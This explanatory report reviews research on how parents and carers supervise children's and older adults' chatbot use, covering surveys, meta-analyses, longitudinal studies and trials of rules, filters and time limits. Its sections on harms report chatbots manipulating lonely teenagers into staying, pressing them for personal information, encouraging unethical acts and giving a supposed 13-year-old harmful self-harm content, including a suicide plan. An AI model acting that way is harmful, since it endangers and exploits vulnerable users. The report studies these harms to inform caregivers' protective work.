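# Caregiver supervision of companion and assistant AI: which kinds reduce harm

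## What caregivers supervise, and the harms at stake

Caregiver supervision of AI is what parents, relatives and paid carers do to influence how someone in their care uses a conversational AI system, so that the system does that person less harm. The person in their care may be a child, an older adult, or someone with dementia or another cognitive impairment. Media researchers call this kind of supervision mediation, and they were studying it long before ChatGPT, mostly by asking parents about television, then video games, then the internet. Almost nobody has yet measured whether supervising AI use makes anyone safer. The nearest evidence comes from those older media and from adult care, and how well it applies to AI depends a good deal on how people use AI and what harms result.

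### Companions and assistants

Companion AI is a chatbot built or used for friendship, emotional support, romance or role-play, such as Character.AI or Replika. Assistant AI is a general chatbot or voice assistant meant for tasks and questions, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Alexa. Researchers make a similar distinction. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a study of adolescents and the chatbot inside Snapchat, reserves the term "social AI" for systems whose main purpose is to meet social needs. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* sorts products into companion and general-assistant platforms.

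The distinction between companion and assistant AI fits products reasonably well, but it fits the way individual young people use them badly. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, looked at what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The families had all installed Aura, a paid parental-monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records keystrokes (some of the researchers work for the company). A language model sorted each child's day on each app by theme, and the team checked its sorting against records that people had labelled by hand. The young people often used companion apps such as Character.AI and CHAI for role-play, and mostly used ChatGPT as a tool. But more than 450 of them also talked to ChatGPT as a friend, more than 250 went to it with sadness or worry, and more than 100 used it for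 romantic role-play. If a parent blocks Character.AI but leaves ChatGPT on the phone, the child may move the same use to ChatGPT.

### How many people this concerns

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, report that 64% had used a chatbot, while 51% of parents thought their teenager had. Many more teenagers had used one for schoolwork (54%) or fun (47%) than for casual conversation (16%) or emotional support or advice (12%).

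*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media, covers younger children. It surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 86% had used some form of AI. That figure includes the AI summaries at the top of search results, so the more relevant figure for supervision is the 67% who had used a chatbot. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, 58% had used one.

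Personal uses look far more common here. Among the children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Part of the gap with Pew's 12% arises because the 37% covers only AI users, and is about 32% of all the children. The rest probably comes from wording, since telling a chatbot about a bad day counts as "discussing your feelings", but a teenager may not think of it as getting emotional support. Surveys elsewhere are closer to the higher figure. In New Zealand, the online-safety organisation Netsafe (2026) found that 30% of 1,202 young people had used AI for advice or emotional support. Zou (2026), in *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds*, reports that over 35% of pupils in a Chinese survey of more than 8,500 chat with AI or share their feelings with it. The children in the Common Sense Media survey mostly named ChatGPT or a Google product as the AI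 they use most, and no companion app appeared on the published list, so much of this talk presumably happens on assistants.

According to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 23% of Americans aged 65 and over used chatbots in February 2026, up from 12% in 2024, though Pew changed the question slightly in between. Only 2% used them for emotional support and 1% for companionship, compared with 20% and 7% of adults under 30. About a quarter of the older group owned a smart speaker. Use for emotional support may grow. *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), from AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, found that 38% of that age group were interested in it. Interest doesn't always lead to use, however, and AARP found much more interest in translation and home safety. Neither organisation gives separate figures for people with cognitive impairment, who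 are also among the least likely to fill in a survey, so their rate of use is unknown.

### The harms

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot so much that going without it is distressing or that it crowds out other people. Maheux and colleagues wrote sample messages to mirror children's real ones without exposing any child, and one illustrates the concern: "I feel like I can't talk to anyone besides you." In the Common Sense Media survey, 11% of young AI users agreed that AI sometimes understands them better than most people do, as did 25% of those who had discussed their feelings with it. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who rarely or never used AI. Common Sense Media notes that a single survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

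Sexual content is the harm with the most direct evidence, because the Aura keyboard recorded it as it happened. A typical case is a child typing out an explicit scene with a chatbot character. Sexual role-play appeared in about 15% of app-days (one child's messages to one app on one day), and 16% of the children did it at least once. It was more common among younger children, and for users under 12 the share of app-days ranged from 11% to 19%, depending on age. The age figures are uncertain because parents entered the ages, a few of which were obviously wrong, and an older sibling may have been using the tablet. The keyboard also recorded only the child's messages, so nobody can tell from the data whether the child or the chatbot steered the conversation toward sex.

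Dangerous advice in a crisis is less common but more serious. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, including a written suicide plan in one case. The review also reports that chatbots have become much better at handling direct statements of suicidal intent but still have more trouble with hints and intent that emerges gradually.

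Chatbots can also displace sleep or schoolwork. As a rough measure of the effect on schoolwork, 16% of children who use AI for homework told Common Sense Media that they struggle to start or finish it without AI, as did 28% of those who use it for homework every day. Neither Pew nor Common Sense Media gave a figure for lost sleep, but an obvious example would be a 14-year-old who talks to a companion character until one in the morning and dozes through first period.

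A person can lose privacy just by telling a chatbot where they live. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported a survey in which 25% of teenagers had given their AI companions their real name, location and personal secrets.

The remaining harms are manipulation and fraud. A character that begs a lonely teenager to stay whenever she tries to log off is manipulating her, whether or not anyone designed it to. Fraud uses manipulation to take money. For example, a criminal could run a chatbot that poses as a widower's online girlfriend and keeps asking him for gift cards. The fraud example is hypothetical, but teenagers do report this kind of pressure to stay.

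### What a self-reported harm is

The widest count of harms comes from Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who direct the Cyberbullying Research Center. They surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of bad experience with chatbots, and 47.1% reported at least one, according to Florida Atlantic University's press release for the study, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*.

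The release gives 47.1% as a share of users in one place and of all the teenagers surveyed in another. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, a guide for parents, applies the figure to users, which fits the rest of the reporting. On that reading, it represents roughly 28% of all the teenagers surveyed, since 60.2% of them had tried a chatbot.

On Gallagher's separate items, 32.3% of users had been asked by a chatbot for personal information that made them uncomfortable, 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured, and 18.7% said a chatbot had encouraged something unethical or illegal. Between 13% and 15% had seen messages promoting self-harm or suicide.

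A self-reported harm is a teenager's statement that a certain kind of exchange took place. It does not establish that she lost sleep, money or anything else afterwards. In the 47.1% figure, a nosy question also counts the same as encouragement to self-harm. The reports depend on memory and interpretation, and embarrassment probably leads to underreporting, since a boy who sought out sexual role-play may not want to mention it. Such data can also be misread. Gallagher's guide describes the 18.7% first as something chatbots did to teenagers and then, a few lines later, as teenagers tricking chatbots past their safety filters. The press release supports only the first reading.

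Survey results depend just as much on how the questions are asked. Common Sense Media asked one broad question, whether a chatbot had ever shown or told the child something that was not OK or not meant for their age, and 17% of chatbot users answered yes. Thirteen specific prompts will remind respondents of more incidents than one broad question. The two surveys also differ on age. Hinduja and Patchin found that 13-year-olds reported more harm than older teenagers across several categories, while in the Common Sense Media data 16- and 17-year-olds reported the most (21%). Neither survey gives a reliable estimate of injury, but both indicate that troubling conversations are common.

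### The kinds of supervision

The father of the 14-year-old who is up at one in the morning with her companion character might want to do something about it.

The father can restrict the girl's use by limiting time, access or content. He might keep the phone in the kitchen overnight, remove the app, or switch off its adult material. Restriction takes two forms, which feel very different to her. Rule-setting announces the limit in advance, and *Talking to your teen about media use*, from CcaM, a University of Amsterdam research centre, gives the example of no phone before bedtime. Reactive restriction imposes the limit on the spot, as when he walks in at one in the morning and orders her to turn the phone off. When software enforces the limits, some researchers call it technical mediation.

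He can talk with her about it, which is active mediation. He asks what the character is like, and explains that it will agree with nearly anything and that its affection is generated text. He leaves her access unchanged and hopes to change how she interprets the conversation.

He can use the app with her, which is called co-use, or co-viewing when the medium is television. Unlike active mediation, co-use does not require him to explain anything. *Children's Privacy Reasoning About Deceptive Patterns in Mobile Apps* (2026) defines it as using media together "without necessarily discussing it".

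Monitoring is checking the child's activity without taking part, for instance by reading the chat log the next day or a weekly summary. The same paper separates monitoring from "supervision", which it defines as staying nearby while the child is online. In ordinary speech, supervision covers everything on this list, and that sense is more useful for caregivers.

An alert is a message that the product sends the father when it detects a serious risk, such as his daughter writing about hurting herself. Monitoring lets him choose when to look and judge what is worrying, but with alerts he relies on the software for both and hears nothing until it sends one. Alerts usually require her account to be linked to his.

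A child might also tell the caregiver. Researchers call this disclosure. The child chooses to do it, though the caregiver's behavior surely affects that choice. Disclosure is not common. In the Common Sense Media survey, 33% of children who had seen something that was not OK told a trusted adult.

All of this applies to an 80-year-old as well as to a teenager. The one large difference is that a daughter's authority to take away her father's chatbot depends on his capacity, meaning his legal and clinical ability to make that decision at that time.

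### Where the categories come from

The basic division of caregiver supervision comes from research on television. In the late 1990s Patti Valkenburg and colleagues telephoned a random sample of Dutch parents, 123 for a pilot and 519 for the main study, and asked what they did about their children's viewing. *Developing a scale to assess three styles of television mediation* (1999) used principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together, and identified three styles: restrictive mediation, instructive mediation (now usually called active) and social coviewing. According to *Parental Mediation of Media Effects*, Amy Nathanson arrived at nearly the same three styles in the same year.

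The resulting questionnaire has 15 items. CcaM's *Television Mediation Scale* reports that the items in each cluster are consistent with one another among both Dutch and American parents, with reliability scores of .79 to .91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that parents have these habits, but not that the habits protect children, which the scale was not meant to measure.

Researchers then applied the scheme to the internet and added to it as devices changed. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) draws on a version that includes technical limits such as filters, and active mediation aimed specifically at online safety. Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) extended this work to generative AI in *Exploring Families’ Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, interviewing 12 families about ChatGPT and describing six family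 types, from "skeptical" to "independent". *What Parents Can See* (2026) starts from their scheme and lists four strategies in it: instructive, restrictive, co-use and supervision. Three of the four are the Dutch television categories under slightly altered names. Interviews with 12 families can show that parents also use these strategies with a chatbot, but not how often or to what effect.

### Harm, and minutes

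Supervision works if it reduces harm, and a drop in minutes of use doesn't show that it has, although minutes are much easier to count. If a father locks the app at ten, the log will show less use, but his daughter's sexual role-play may have moved to the afternoon or to a friend's phone. If he talks to her instead, she may chat as long as before but stop giving out her address. Maheux and colleagues expect the nature of these conversations to matter more for well-being than their amount, though they measured no outcomes and so could not check. Time is still relevant, since the children in their data typed the most on days that involved violence or sexual role-play. For sleep, measuring time is nearly the same as measuring harm, because use after midnight more or less is the harm.

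## What surveys of families can and cannot show

Most research on supervision comes from surveys. Researchers ask parents or children what the parents do about television, games or phones and how the child is doing, then measure how closely the answers are related. The usual measure is the correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1. A negative r between rules and aggression means that children with more rules tend to be less aggressive, and an r of 0 means that the two don't rise or fall together. Single surveys often contradict each other, so it helps to look first at meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

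### How big the pooled correlations are

In *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?*, Collier, Coyne and colleagues (2016) pooled 57 studies of how parents handle children's media use, analyzing restriction, active mediation and co-viewing separately. The outcomes were children's media use, aggression, sexual behavior and substance use. Restriction was associated with slightly lower levels of the four outcomes combined, and co-viewing with slightly higher levels. Active mediation had no significant link to the combined outcomes, but it was associated with less aggression, sexual behavior and substance use when each was analyzed separately.

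| Supervision | Outcome | r | Variation accounted for | Children with the outcome: supervised vs. others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | All four together | -.06 | 0.36% | 47% vs. 53% |
| Co-viewing | All four together | +.09 | 0.81% | 54.5% vs. 45.5% |
| Active mediation | Aggression | -.08 | 0.64% | 46% vs. 54% |
| Active mediation | Sexual behavior | -.06 | 0.36% | 47% vs. 53% |
| Active mediation | Substance use | -.11 | 1.21% | 44.5% vs. 55.5% |

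The first three columns come from Collier and colleagues, and the last two express r in other terms. Squaring r gives the share of the variation among children that goes along with differences between their parents. For restriction, r is .06, so that share is 0.36%, and over 99% of the variation among children is not associated with how restrictive their parents are.

The last column expresses the same correlation as a comparison of two groups. Suppose that 100 of 200 children have restrictive parents, and that half of the 200 have some bad outcome. An r of -.06 then means that 47 of the 100 restricted children have the outcome, compared with 53 of the other 100. A gap of six children in a hundred sounds much larger than 0.36% of the variance, though it's the same result. The gap also depends on how common the outcome is. If only 5% of all the children have it, an r of -.06 means that about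 3.7% of the restricted group and 6.3% of the rest have it. That gap is smaller in absolute terms, but the outcome is about 70% more common in the unrestricted group.

So a practice with a small r may still be worthwhile. If a rule about phones at night spared six children in a hundred from harm, or even two or three, most parents would want it. But r can't show whether the rule caused the difference.

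The co-viewing figure is easy to misread because one of the four outcomes is how much media the child uses. A family that watches television together in the evening will probably watch more of it, which raises the correlation even if no one is harmed.

A later meta-analysis, from 2023, covered only problematic use, meaning gaming disorder, social media disorder and problematic media use in general. It included 41 studies, with 47,264 young people aged 5 to 22 and 77,494 parents and carers. The earlier pattern was reversed, with active mediation and co-use significantly linked to problematic use and restriction not. A significant link is probably not zero, but it may be tiny. It also doesn't necessarily mean that talking helps, since parents may well talk more to a child who is already in trouble. The results also varied between subgroups of studies.

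A pooled figure for restriction can be near zero because it mixes setting rules with stepping in reactively. Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices*, asked Dutch adolescents about the two separately. In their first survey, adolescents with more rules had fewer symptoms of problematic social media use (r = -.16), and adolescents whose parents stepped in more often had more symptoms (r = .18). In a single "restriction" score, these opposite associations would largely cancel out.

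### Trouble prompts supervision

Suppose the father of the 14-year-old fills in a questionnaire the week after he found her awake at one in the morning. She has had a bad month, and he has just started reading her chat log. His answers will describe a closely monitored child who is doing badly. Someone looking only at the data could conclude that the supervision caused her trouble, when her trouble led to the supervision. Researchers call this reverse causation.

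The effect can be strong enough to hide the benefit of supervision that works. Suppose that 100 of 200 children have a problem with their phone use. The parents of 60 of them start monitoring, but the parents of only 20 of the other children do, and monitoring clears up the problem for a quarter of the 60. A survey taken afterwards will find 80 monitored children, 45 of whom have a problem (56%), and 120 unmonitored children, 40 of whom have one (33%). The correlation between monitoring and problems is about +.23, twice as strong as any in the table above. A reader would conclude that monitoring makes things worse, although in this example it cleared up the problem for 15 children and harmed none.

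The numbers are invented, but the assumption behind them, that worried parents supervise more, is hardly far-fetched.

Other biases flatter supervision. The Institute for Family Studies' *How Parenting and Self-Control Mediate the Link Between Social Media Use* reports that American adolescents whose parent restricts screen time use social media for 1.7 fewer hours a day, on average, than those whose parent doesn't. The same analysis found less use among teenagers who have a closer relationship with their caregivers and who spend less time unsupervised. Households with firm rules may well be calmer and better staffed in the evenings, and in that case the rules get credit for all of it. (This finding is also about hours, not harm.)

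So the true effect of restriction could be larger or smaller than an r of -.06, or zero. More surveys of the same kind won't show which, however many families take part, because they all have the same problem.

### Following the same families

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps because it can record what came first. Geurts and colleagues started with 1,928 pupils aged 10 to 16 at eight Dutch secondary schools and gave them questionnaires in class in early 2016, 2017 and 2018.

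The adolescents answered all the questions, including those about their parents. For symptoms, they answered yes or no to nine questions, such as whether they had regularly been unable to think of anything but the next chance to use social media. For rules, they answered questions such as whether they could take a smartphone to the bedroom on a school night. For reactive restriction, they said how often a parent told them to turn the device off or gave them, say, five more minutes.

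The team then used a statistical model that compares each family with itself. It estimates a family's usual level of rules over the three years and measures how far each year differs from that level. A mother's strictness therefore affects the results only in years when it differs from her usual level. The model then tests whether a departure from the usual level in one year predicts a departure in something else the next year.

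Adolescents with more symptoms than expected in one year reported fewer rules the next year (a standardised coefficient of about -0.25) and more reactive restriction (about 0.25). Under the study's benchmarks, 0.12 is already a large effect. The associations between more rules or more reactive restriction than usual and symptoms a year later could not be distinguished from zero.

Geurts and colleagues suggest that some parents stop insisting on rules that don't seem to be working and end up interrupting their child by shouting up the stairs instead. Research on teenage drinking has similarly found that parents relax their rules about alcohol once their child has started to drink. Geurts and colleagues also suggest that an adolescent who is preoccupied with social media may notice and resent each interruption more, and so report more of them even when the parents have changed nothing.

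This is the best evidence of reverse causation in this area. The other finding, that restriction doesn't reduce symptoms, is weaker than it looks.

The estimates are imprecise. The coefficient for rules on later symptoms was 0.07, and its standard error implies a plausible range of roughly -0.05 to 0.19. For reactive restriction, the range is about -0.14 to 0.06. By the study's benchmarks, 0.03 is a small effect and 0.07 a moderate one, so the study could easily have missed a modest protective effect of rules. Reactive restriction could even have a large protective effect.

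Many pupils also dropped out. Of the 1,928 who began, 1,420 took part in the second year and only 712 in the third, mostly because whole classes or schools couldn't find time for the survey. Those who stayed had started out with fewer symptoms and more rules than those who left, and more of them were in the higher school tracks. The method uses whatever answers each pupil gave, which reduces the effect of the dropout, but the study has the least data on the adolescents who were in the most trouble.

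Comparing each family with itself also works better for the parents' data than for the children's. The team detected no stable differences in symptoms between adolescents, so they removed that part of the model. Each child's symptoms are therefore measured against the whole sample's average that year, and the results may still reflect some differences between families.

The surveys were also a year apart, so they could pick up only effects that last. If a father takes the phone out of the bedroom, his daughter may sleep better that week, but if he gives it back in March, the benefit may be gone long before the next questionnaire. The questionnaire covered symptoms of addiction but not sleep or anything that happened to the adolescent online, and a child can have no symptoms of addiction and still be sending her address to strangers.

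Geurts and colleagues say it would be premature to conclude that limits don't work. Limits may help only some adolescents, or only when parents set them in a certain way. They may also work best early. Dutch children typically get their first smartphone at about nine, so most of these adolescents had probably had one for years when the study began. Strict rules about alcohol protect mainly children who haven't started drinking, and the researchers think the same might be true of these limits. An earlier study they cite, which compared different families with each other, found that rules had a marginally significant protective effect on girls.

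### Project MYST

The best-known survey of this kind is Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), which Meta, the owner of Instagram, ran with the University of Chicago and never published. It followed about 1,000 American teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. The public learned of it in February 2026, when lawyers suing Meta used it at two trials. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Google lawyer on YouTube* that Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer in the Los Angeles trial, told jurors the study had found that parental supervision and controls had little impact. The Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* reports that jurors in Santa Fe heard that 1 in 3 teenagers and 1 in 10 parents in the study had reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms.

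The fullest account of the study comes from Rachel Lanier, who tried the Los Angeles case for the plaintiff with her father, Mark Lanier, and described it to a Senate subcommittee in May. *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (Lanier, 2026) relies on an internal Meta report from March 2024 that was still marked as work in progress.

MYST is unusual because Meta linked the survey answers to the teenagers' actual activity on Instagram, so it covers both attentiveness, which is roughly how far teenagers feel in control of their use, and what they did on the app. By Lanier's account, attentiveness had no association with whether parents followed their teenagers on social media, monitored their accounts or set rules. Teenagers whose parents monitored their accounts scored higher on a measure of potentially problematic use and spent more time on Instagram. Those whose parents followed them also spent more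 time there and opened the app more often.

Lanier fairly describes supervision as "a marker" of problematic use, but her conclusion that the platform's design overwhelms parents' efforts entirely doesn't follow. We would need to know how much these teenagers would have used Instagram without supervision to tell whether it failed, and we can't learn that from a correlation. In the invented example above, monitoring cured a quarter of the troubled children who got it, and the survey results still looked just like MYST's.

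Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist whom New Mexico paid to testify, told jurors in Santa Fe that heavy users were more likely to have parents who were "trying to supervise, manage" and get them to stop. She meant this as a defence of the parents, and it is a good one. It also suggests reverse causation, in which heavy use leads parents to supervise more. The heaviest users could then have the most closely involved parents even if supervision helped.

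Stressful events, such as bullying or trouble at home, may also be a third factor in MYST. Teenagers who had been through them reported less control over their use, and such events could easily make a parent more watchful.

ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) reports that Meta replied in court that the study asked whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not whether they were clinically addicted. That is true of the survey answers, and of much of the research on problematic use, which rarely involves a diagnosis. But it doesn't address the Instagram records, which don't depend on anyone's feelings. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he couldn't recall the details of the study and confirmed that Meta hadn't published it. In January, before MYST came out, Meta had complained more generally in *Beyond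 the Headlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs' lawyers were quoting its internal documents selectively.

Meta has teenagers' activity records and presumably knows when a parent switched on Instagram's supervision tools, so it could compare a teenager's use in the weeks before and after. This would be less reliable than a trial, because parents tend to step in when things are at their worst, and things often improve a little after that anyway. It would still show more than comparing supervised teenagers with unsupervised ones.

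### Trials that train parents

Randomised trials avoid reverse causation because chance, rather than the child's behavior, decides which families get help. Several research groups have run trials of programs that teach parents about screens and online safety. Parents in the comparison group typically get nothing or go on a waiting list.

*Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices* (Zgambo, Anyango and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 studies of such training, six of them randomised. The programmes lasted from a single session to nine weeks, and in most of the studies more than 80% of the parents were mothers. The children ranged from toddlers to teenagers.

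Five of the randomised trials, with 1,091 participants, measured children's screen time. On average, the training reduced it by 0.47 standard deviations (Hedges g = -0.47, 95% confidence interval -0.85 to -0.08). This means the average child whose parents had the training spent less time on screens than about 68% of the children whose parents didn't. The effect is equivalent to a correlation of roughly -.23, nearly four times the size of the figure for restriction in Collier and colleagues.

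The results behind this average varied widely, however, from almost no effect (-0.05) to a very large one (-1.22), and 88% of the variation reflects real differences between the trials rather than chance. The near-zero result came from the trial that compared the training with ordinary care. The largest came from the only web-based programme, whose comparison families were on a waiting list. There are too few trials to tell whether the comparison group, the format or something else explains the gap.

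Another weakness is that only two of the six randomised trials clearly kept the people assessing the outcomes from knowing which families had been trained. A mother who has just spent four weeks learning that her son watches too much may unintentionally report half an hour less than he actually watches.

Zgambo and colleagues also pooled three studies without random assignment, but the result is too unreliable to use. The estimate is a g of 1.90 toward more screen time, from only 151 participants, with an interval from -4.36 to 8.16. That interval is compatible with training nearly eliminating screen time or multiplying it. The review reports a p-value below .001 for this estimate, which is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero. The abstract gives the disagreement between the three studies as 0%, while the main text gives it as 99.71%. When the team left out one of the three, which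 had 12 participants, the combined result, which had covered all eight studies, went from no clear effect to a clear reduction.

Training changed what parents knew and intended. For example, after one session on cyberbullying, parents were more likely to say they would talk to their child about saving evidence and telling an adult. Their behavior changed much less. Across the studies that measured it, the review found significant improvements only in parents' efforts to cut their children's screen time and in the parents' own screen time. The first improvement had faded two months later. Parents' rules about television and gaming, their monitoring of games and their explanations of what the child was seeing stayed about the same. Trials that test limits directly are better evidence on whether limits work than trials that teach parents about them.

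Hardly any of these studies measured harm. The exception was a Turkish study that taught parents about cyberbullying and then asked their adolescents about it. The parents became more aware of cyberbullying, but their children reported no significant change in bullying others or being bullied. With 33 families in one group and 31 in the other, the study would probably have missed anything but a large effect. No study in the review measured exposure to inappropriate content, grooming or sexual exploitation, which are much closer than screen time to what worries parents about a chatbot. Zgambo and colleagues ask future researchers to measure these outcomes.

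## Limits on time, access and content

The father of the 14-year-old can limit how long she talks to her companion character, what she can do with it, or whether she has it at all. A limit of an hour a day doesn't control what happens in that hour, and switching off sexual content doesn't keep her from using the app at one in the morning. Deleting the app addresses both problems unless she finds a similar app elsewhere. Surveys usually combine these limits into one restriction score, so he can't use the results to choose between them. A few trials and laws are more useful because each changed mainly one thing.

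### A weekly budget for television

Thomas Robinson of Stanford University and colleagues ran the best-known trial of a time limit in two public elementary schools in San Jose, California, in the 1990s, and reported it in *Effects of Reducing Children's Television and Video Game Use on Aggressive Behavior* (2001). They chose two schools with similar pupils and picked one at random to teach its third and fourth graders, aged about nine, an 18-lesson course over six months. The children first recorded how much they watched, then tried to go ten days without television, videos or video games, and then tried to keep to a budget of seven hours a week. Their parents got newsletters and a device that could lock the television once the budget ran out. The other school carried on as usual.

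Children who took the course reported watching about 15 hours of television a week before it and about 9 after. At the other school, viewing fell only from about 15.5 hours to 14.5. The researchers also measured aggression, mainly by having classmates rate one another in September and again in April. The ratings improved by 2.4 percentage points more at the school with the course (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.6). Playground observers there also counted about one fewer act of verbal aggression per child every ten minutes. Physical aggression and parents' reports of their children's behavior also favored the school with the course, but chance could explain those differences.

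So a time limit reduced a harm as well as the hours, which hardly any other study of restriction can show. But Robinson's team randomised two schools rather than individual children. If the school with the course also got a stricter playground monitor that winter, or its worst bully moved away, the ratings there would improve and the change would be wrongly attributed to the course. The team adjusted for the September scores, which removes differences that already existed between the schools, but not the effects of anything that happened at one of them during the year.

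Suppose that just 2% of the variation in aggression comes from things that all the children at a school share. The standard formula then multiplies the variance of the result by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.02, where m is the number of children per school. With about 100 children per school, the variance roughly triples and the confidence interval becomes about 1.7 times as wide. It would run from 6.2 points better to 1.4 points worse, so the headline result would no longer be statistically significant. The 2% is an assumption, and the true figure can't be estimated from the trial because it had only one school in each group.

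The course also combined the time limit with 18 lessons about the children's own habits, a shared challenge, and classmates doing the same thing. A parent who only sets a seven-hour budget is doing much less. This may be part of why Geurts and colleagues, who studied ordinary household rules, found no effect on Dutch teenagers a year later. Nobody has compared the budget alone with the lessons alone.

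### Better programs, the same hours

*Modifying media content for preschool children* (Christakis, Garrison and colleagues, 2013) tested changing what children watched without trying to reduce their total hours. The researchers recruited 565 parents of 3- to 5-year-olds through pediatric practices in the Seattle area and helped half of them replace violent programs with educational programs and programs that show children being kind and cooperative. According to Seattle Children's, the hospital where the researchers worked, the help involved a home visit, several follow-up calls, and mailings from a case manager, who pointed parents to published age ratings. The other parents received advice about nutrition, which made the comparison fairer than one with a waiting list because both groups got some attention from the researchers.

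The team scored the children on a standard questionnaire about social skills and behavior problems. At six months, children in the program scored 2.11 points better on average (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 3.44). The width of the interval suggests a gain of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which would put the average child in the program ahead of about 60% of children not in the program. The effect is modest but reasonable for advice about television.

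Most of the gain came from better social competence (1.04 points) and less aggressive or disruptive behavior (0.68). Anxious and withdrawn behavior improved by 0.42, but that could have been chance. At twelve months the improvement in disruptive behavior was no longer statistically significant (p = .05). Christakis and colleagues report that the effects had hardly shrunk, so the change mostly reflects a result moving from just inside the usual threshold to just outside it.

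Boys from low-income families seemed to gain the most, at 6.48 points (interval 1.60 to 11.37), but subgroup results often shrink in repeat studies. Parents also knew which advice they had received, which may have influenced what they reported about their children.

Viewing time rose slightly in both groups, but the mix of content changed. Families who got nutrition advice watched more violent content, while the others watched more prosocial content. The program would have looked like a failure to a parent who considered only viewing time.

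The San Jose course cut children's viewing hours but let them choose what to watch, while the Seattle program changed what children watched without limiting their hours. Both reduced bad behavior by a small amount. Both results could be explained by violent programs causing bad behavior, since children who watch less television see fewer of them. In that case, limiting hours would be a crude way of limiting violent content. But less television could also help by making room for sleep or play, and the trials can't distinguish between these effects.

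The Seattle program also tested more than content. The case managers encouraged parents to watch with their children, so some of the gain may come from co-viewing. The program also replaced shows rather than only removing them, which gives a 4-year-old much less reason to resist. Simpler advice may be enough to change viewing, at least by parents' own account. In *The effect of primary care interventions on children's media viewing habits*, parents who got a handout at a clinic had about 3.4 times the main control group's odds of reporting a change in their child's exposure to violence.

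### Home filters

Using case managers and picture books takes a lot of work, and most parents who want to limit content are offered software instead. A home internet filter blocks websites that its maker has classed as unsuitable. The best-known tests of whether these filters work are two studies by Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the University of Oxford, neither of which is a trial.

The first, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Przybylski and Nash), used 2015 interviews with 515 British 12- to 15-year-olds and their caregivers. About one in seven of the children had had at least one of seven bad experiences online in the past year, such as getting a scary message or having a password stolen. Children in filtered homes were no less likely to have had any of them, and somewhat more likely to have felt pressure to share photos or information.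 The sample was small for this purpose, as only 71 children reported a bad experience, and 123 of the parents didn't know whether they had a filter. A filter against pornography also wouldn't stop several of the experiences on the list, like being cheated out of money or impersonated.

In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, Przybylski and Nash studied content that filters are designed to block. They first used a 2010 survey of 13,176 pairs of children and caregivers, mostly in the European Union. In homes without a filter, 23% of the children had seen sexual images or video in the past year, compared with 16% in homes with one. The researchers estimated that 15 households would have to use a filter to keep one child from seeing sexual material of any kind. The number was 17 for nudity and 77 for violent pornography. They had wanted a number below 10, and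 concluded that the benefit was too small to matter in practice.

That bar comes from medicine, where treating ten patients to help one can mean bills and side effects for all ten. Switching on a filter once is much less of a burden, so 15 households per child helped would be a decent result if the filter caused the difference. But much of the difference probably has other causes. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use a filter as parents of 16-year-olds (29% against 15%), and 11-year-olds were far less likely to have seen sexual material (7.5% against 35.4%). The comparison did not adjust for age. If filters had no effect and there were equal numbers of children at each age, age alone would produce a gap of about 3 points, nearly half of the 7-point gap.

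The second part of the study was stricter because the researchers published their analysis plan before collecting data from 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds, which prevents anyone from choosing a favorable comparison afterward. In homes with and without filters, 39% of the children had seen sexual material in the past six months. For violent pornography, the figure was 14% in homes with filters and 7% in homes without.

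Filters are unlikely to lead children to violent pornography. More likely, some parents installed a filter after finding such material on their son's laptop. The answers about filters are also unreliable, because British internet providers had begun switching them on by default for new customers, and some parents who said they didn't use one probably had one. Even so, a filter that worked well should have shown a benefit in at least one of these comparisons. Teenagers can also go online using mobile data or at friends' homes that have no filter. Przybylski and Nash asked for a randomised trial in both papers.

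Filters also block things that children have good reasons to look for. A filter meant to block pornography may also block sexual health pages for a gay 15-year-old who has nobody to ask at home. Home filters are even cruder with chatbots, because homework help and explicit role-play come from the same web address. Only the company can block the role-play and allow the homework help, as the teen modes in some AI products try to do.

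### Playing time set by law

A government can limit time without relying on individual parents, and China has gone furthest. From November 2019, under-18s could play online games for at most 90 minutes a day (three hours on public holidays), and not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players register with an official ID, and the game logs minors out when their time is up.

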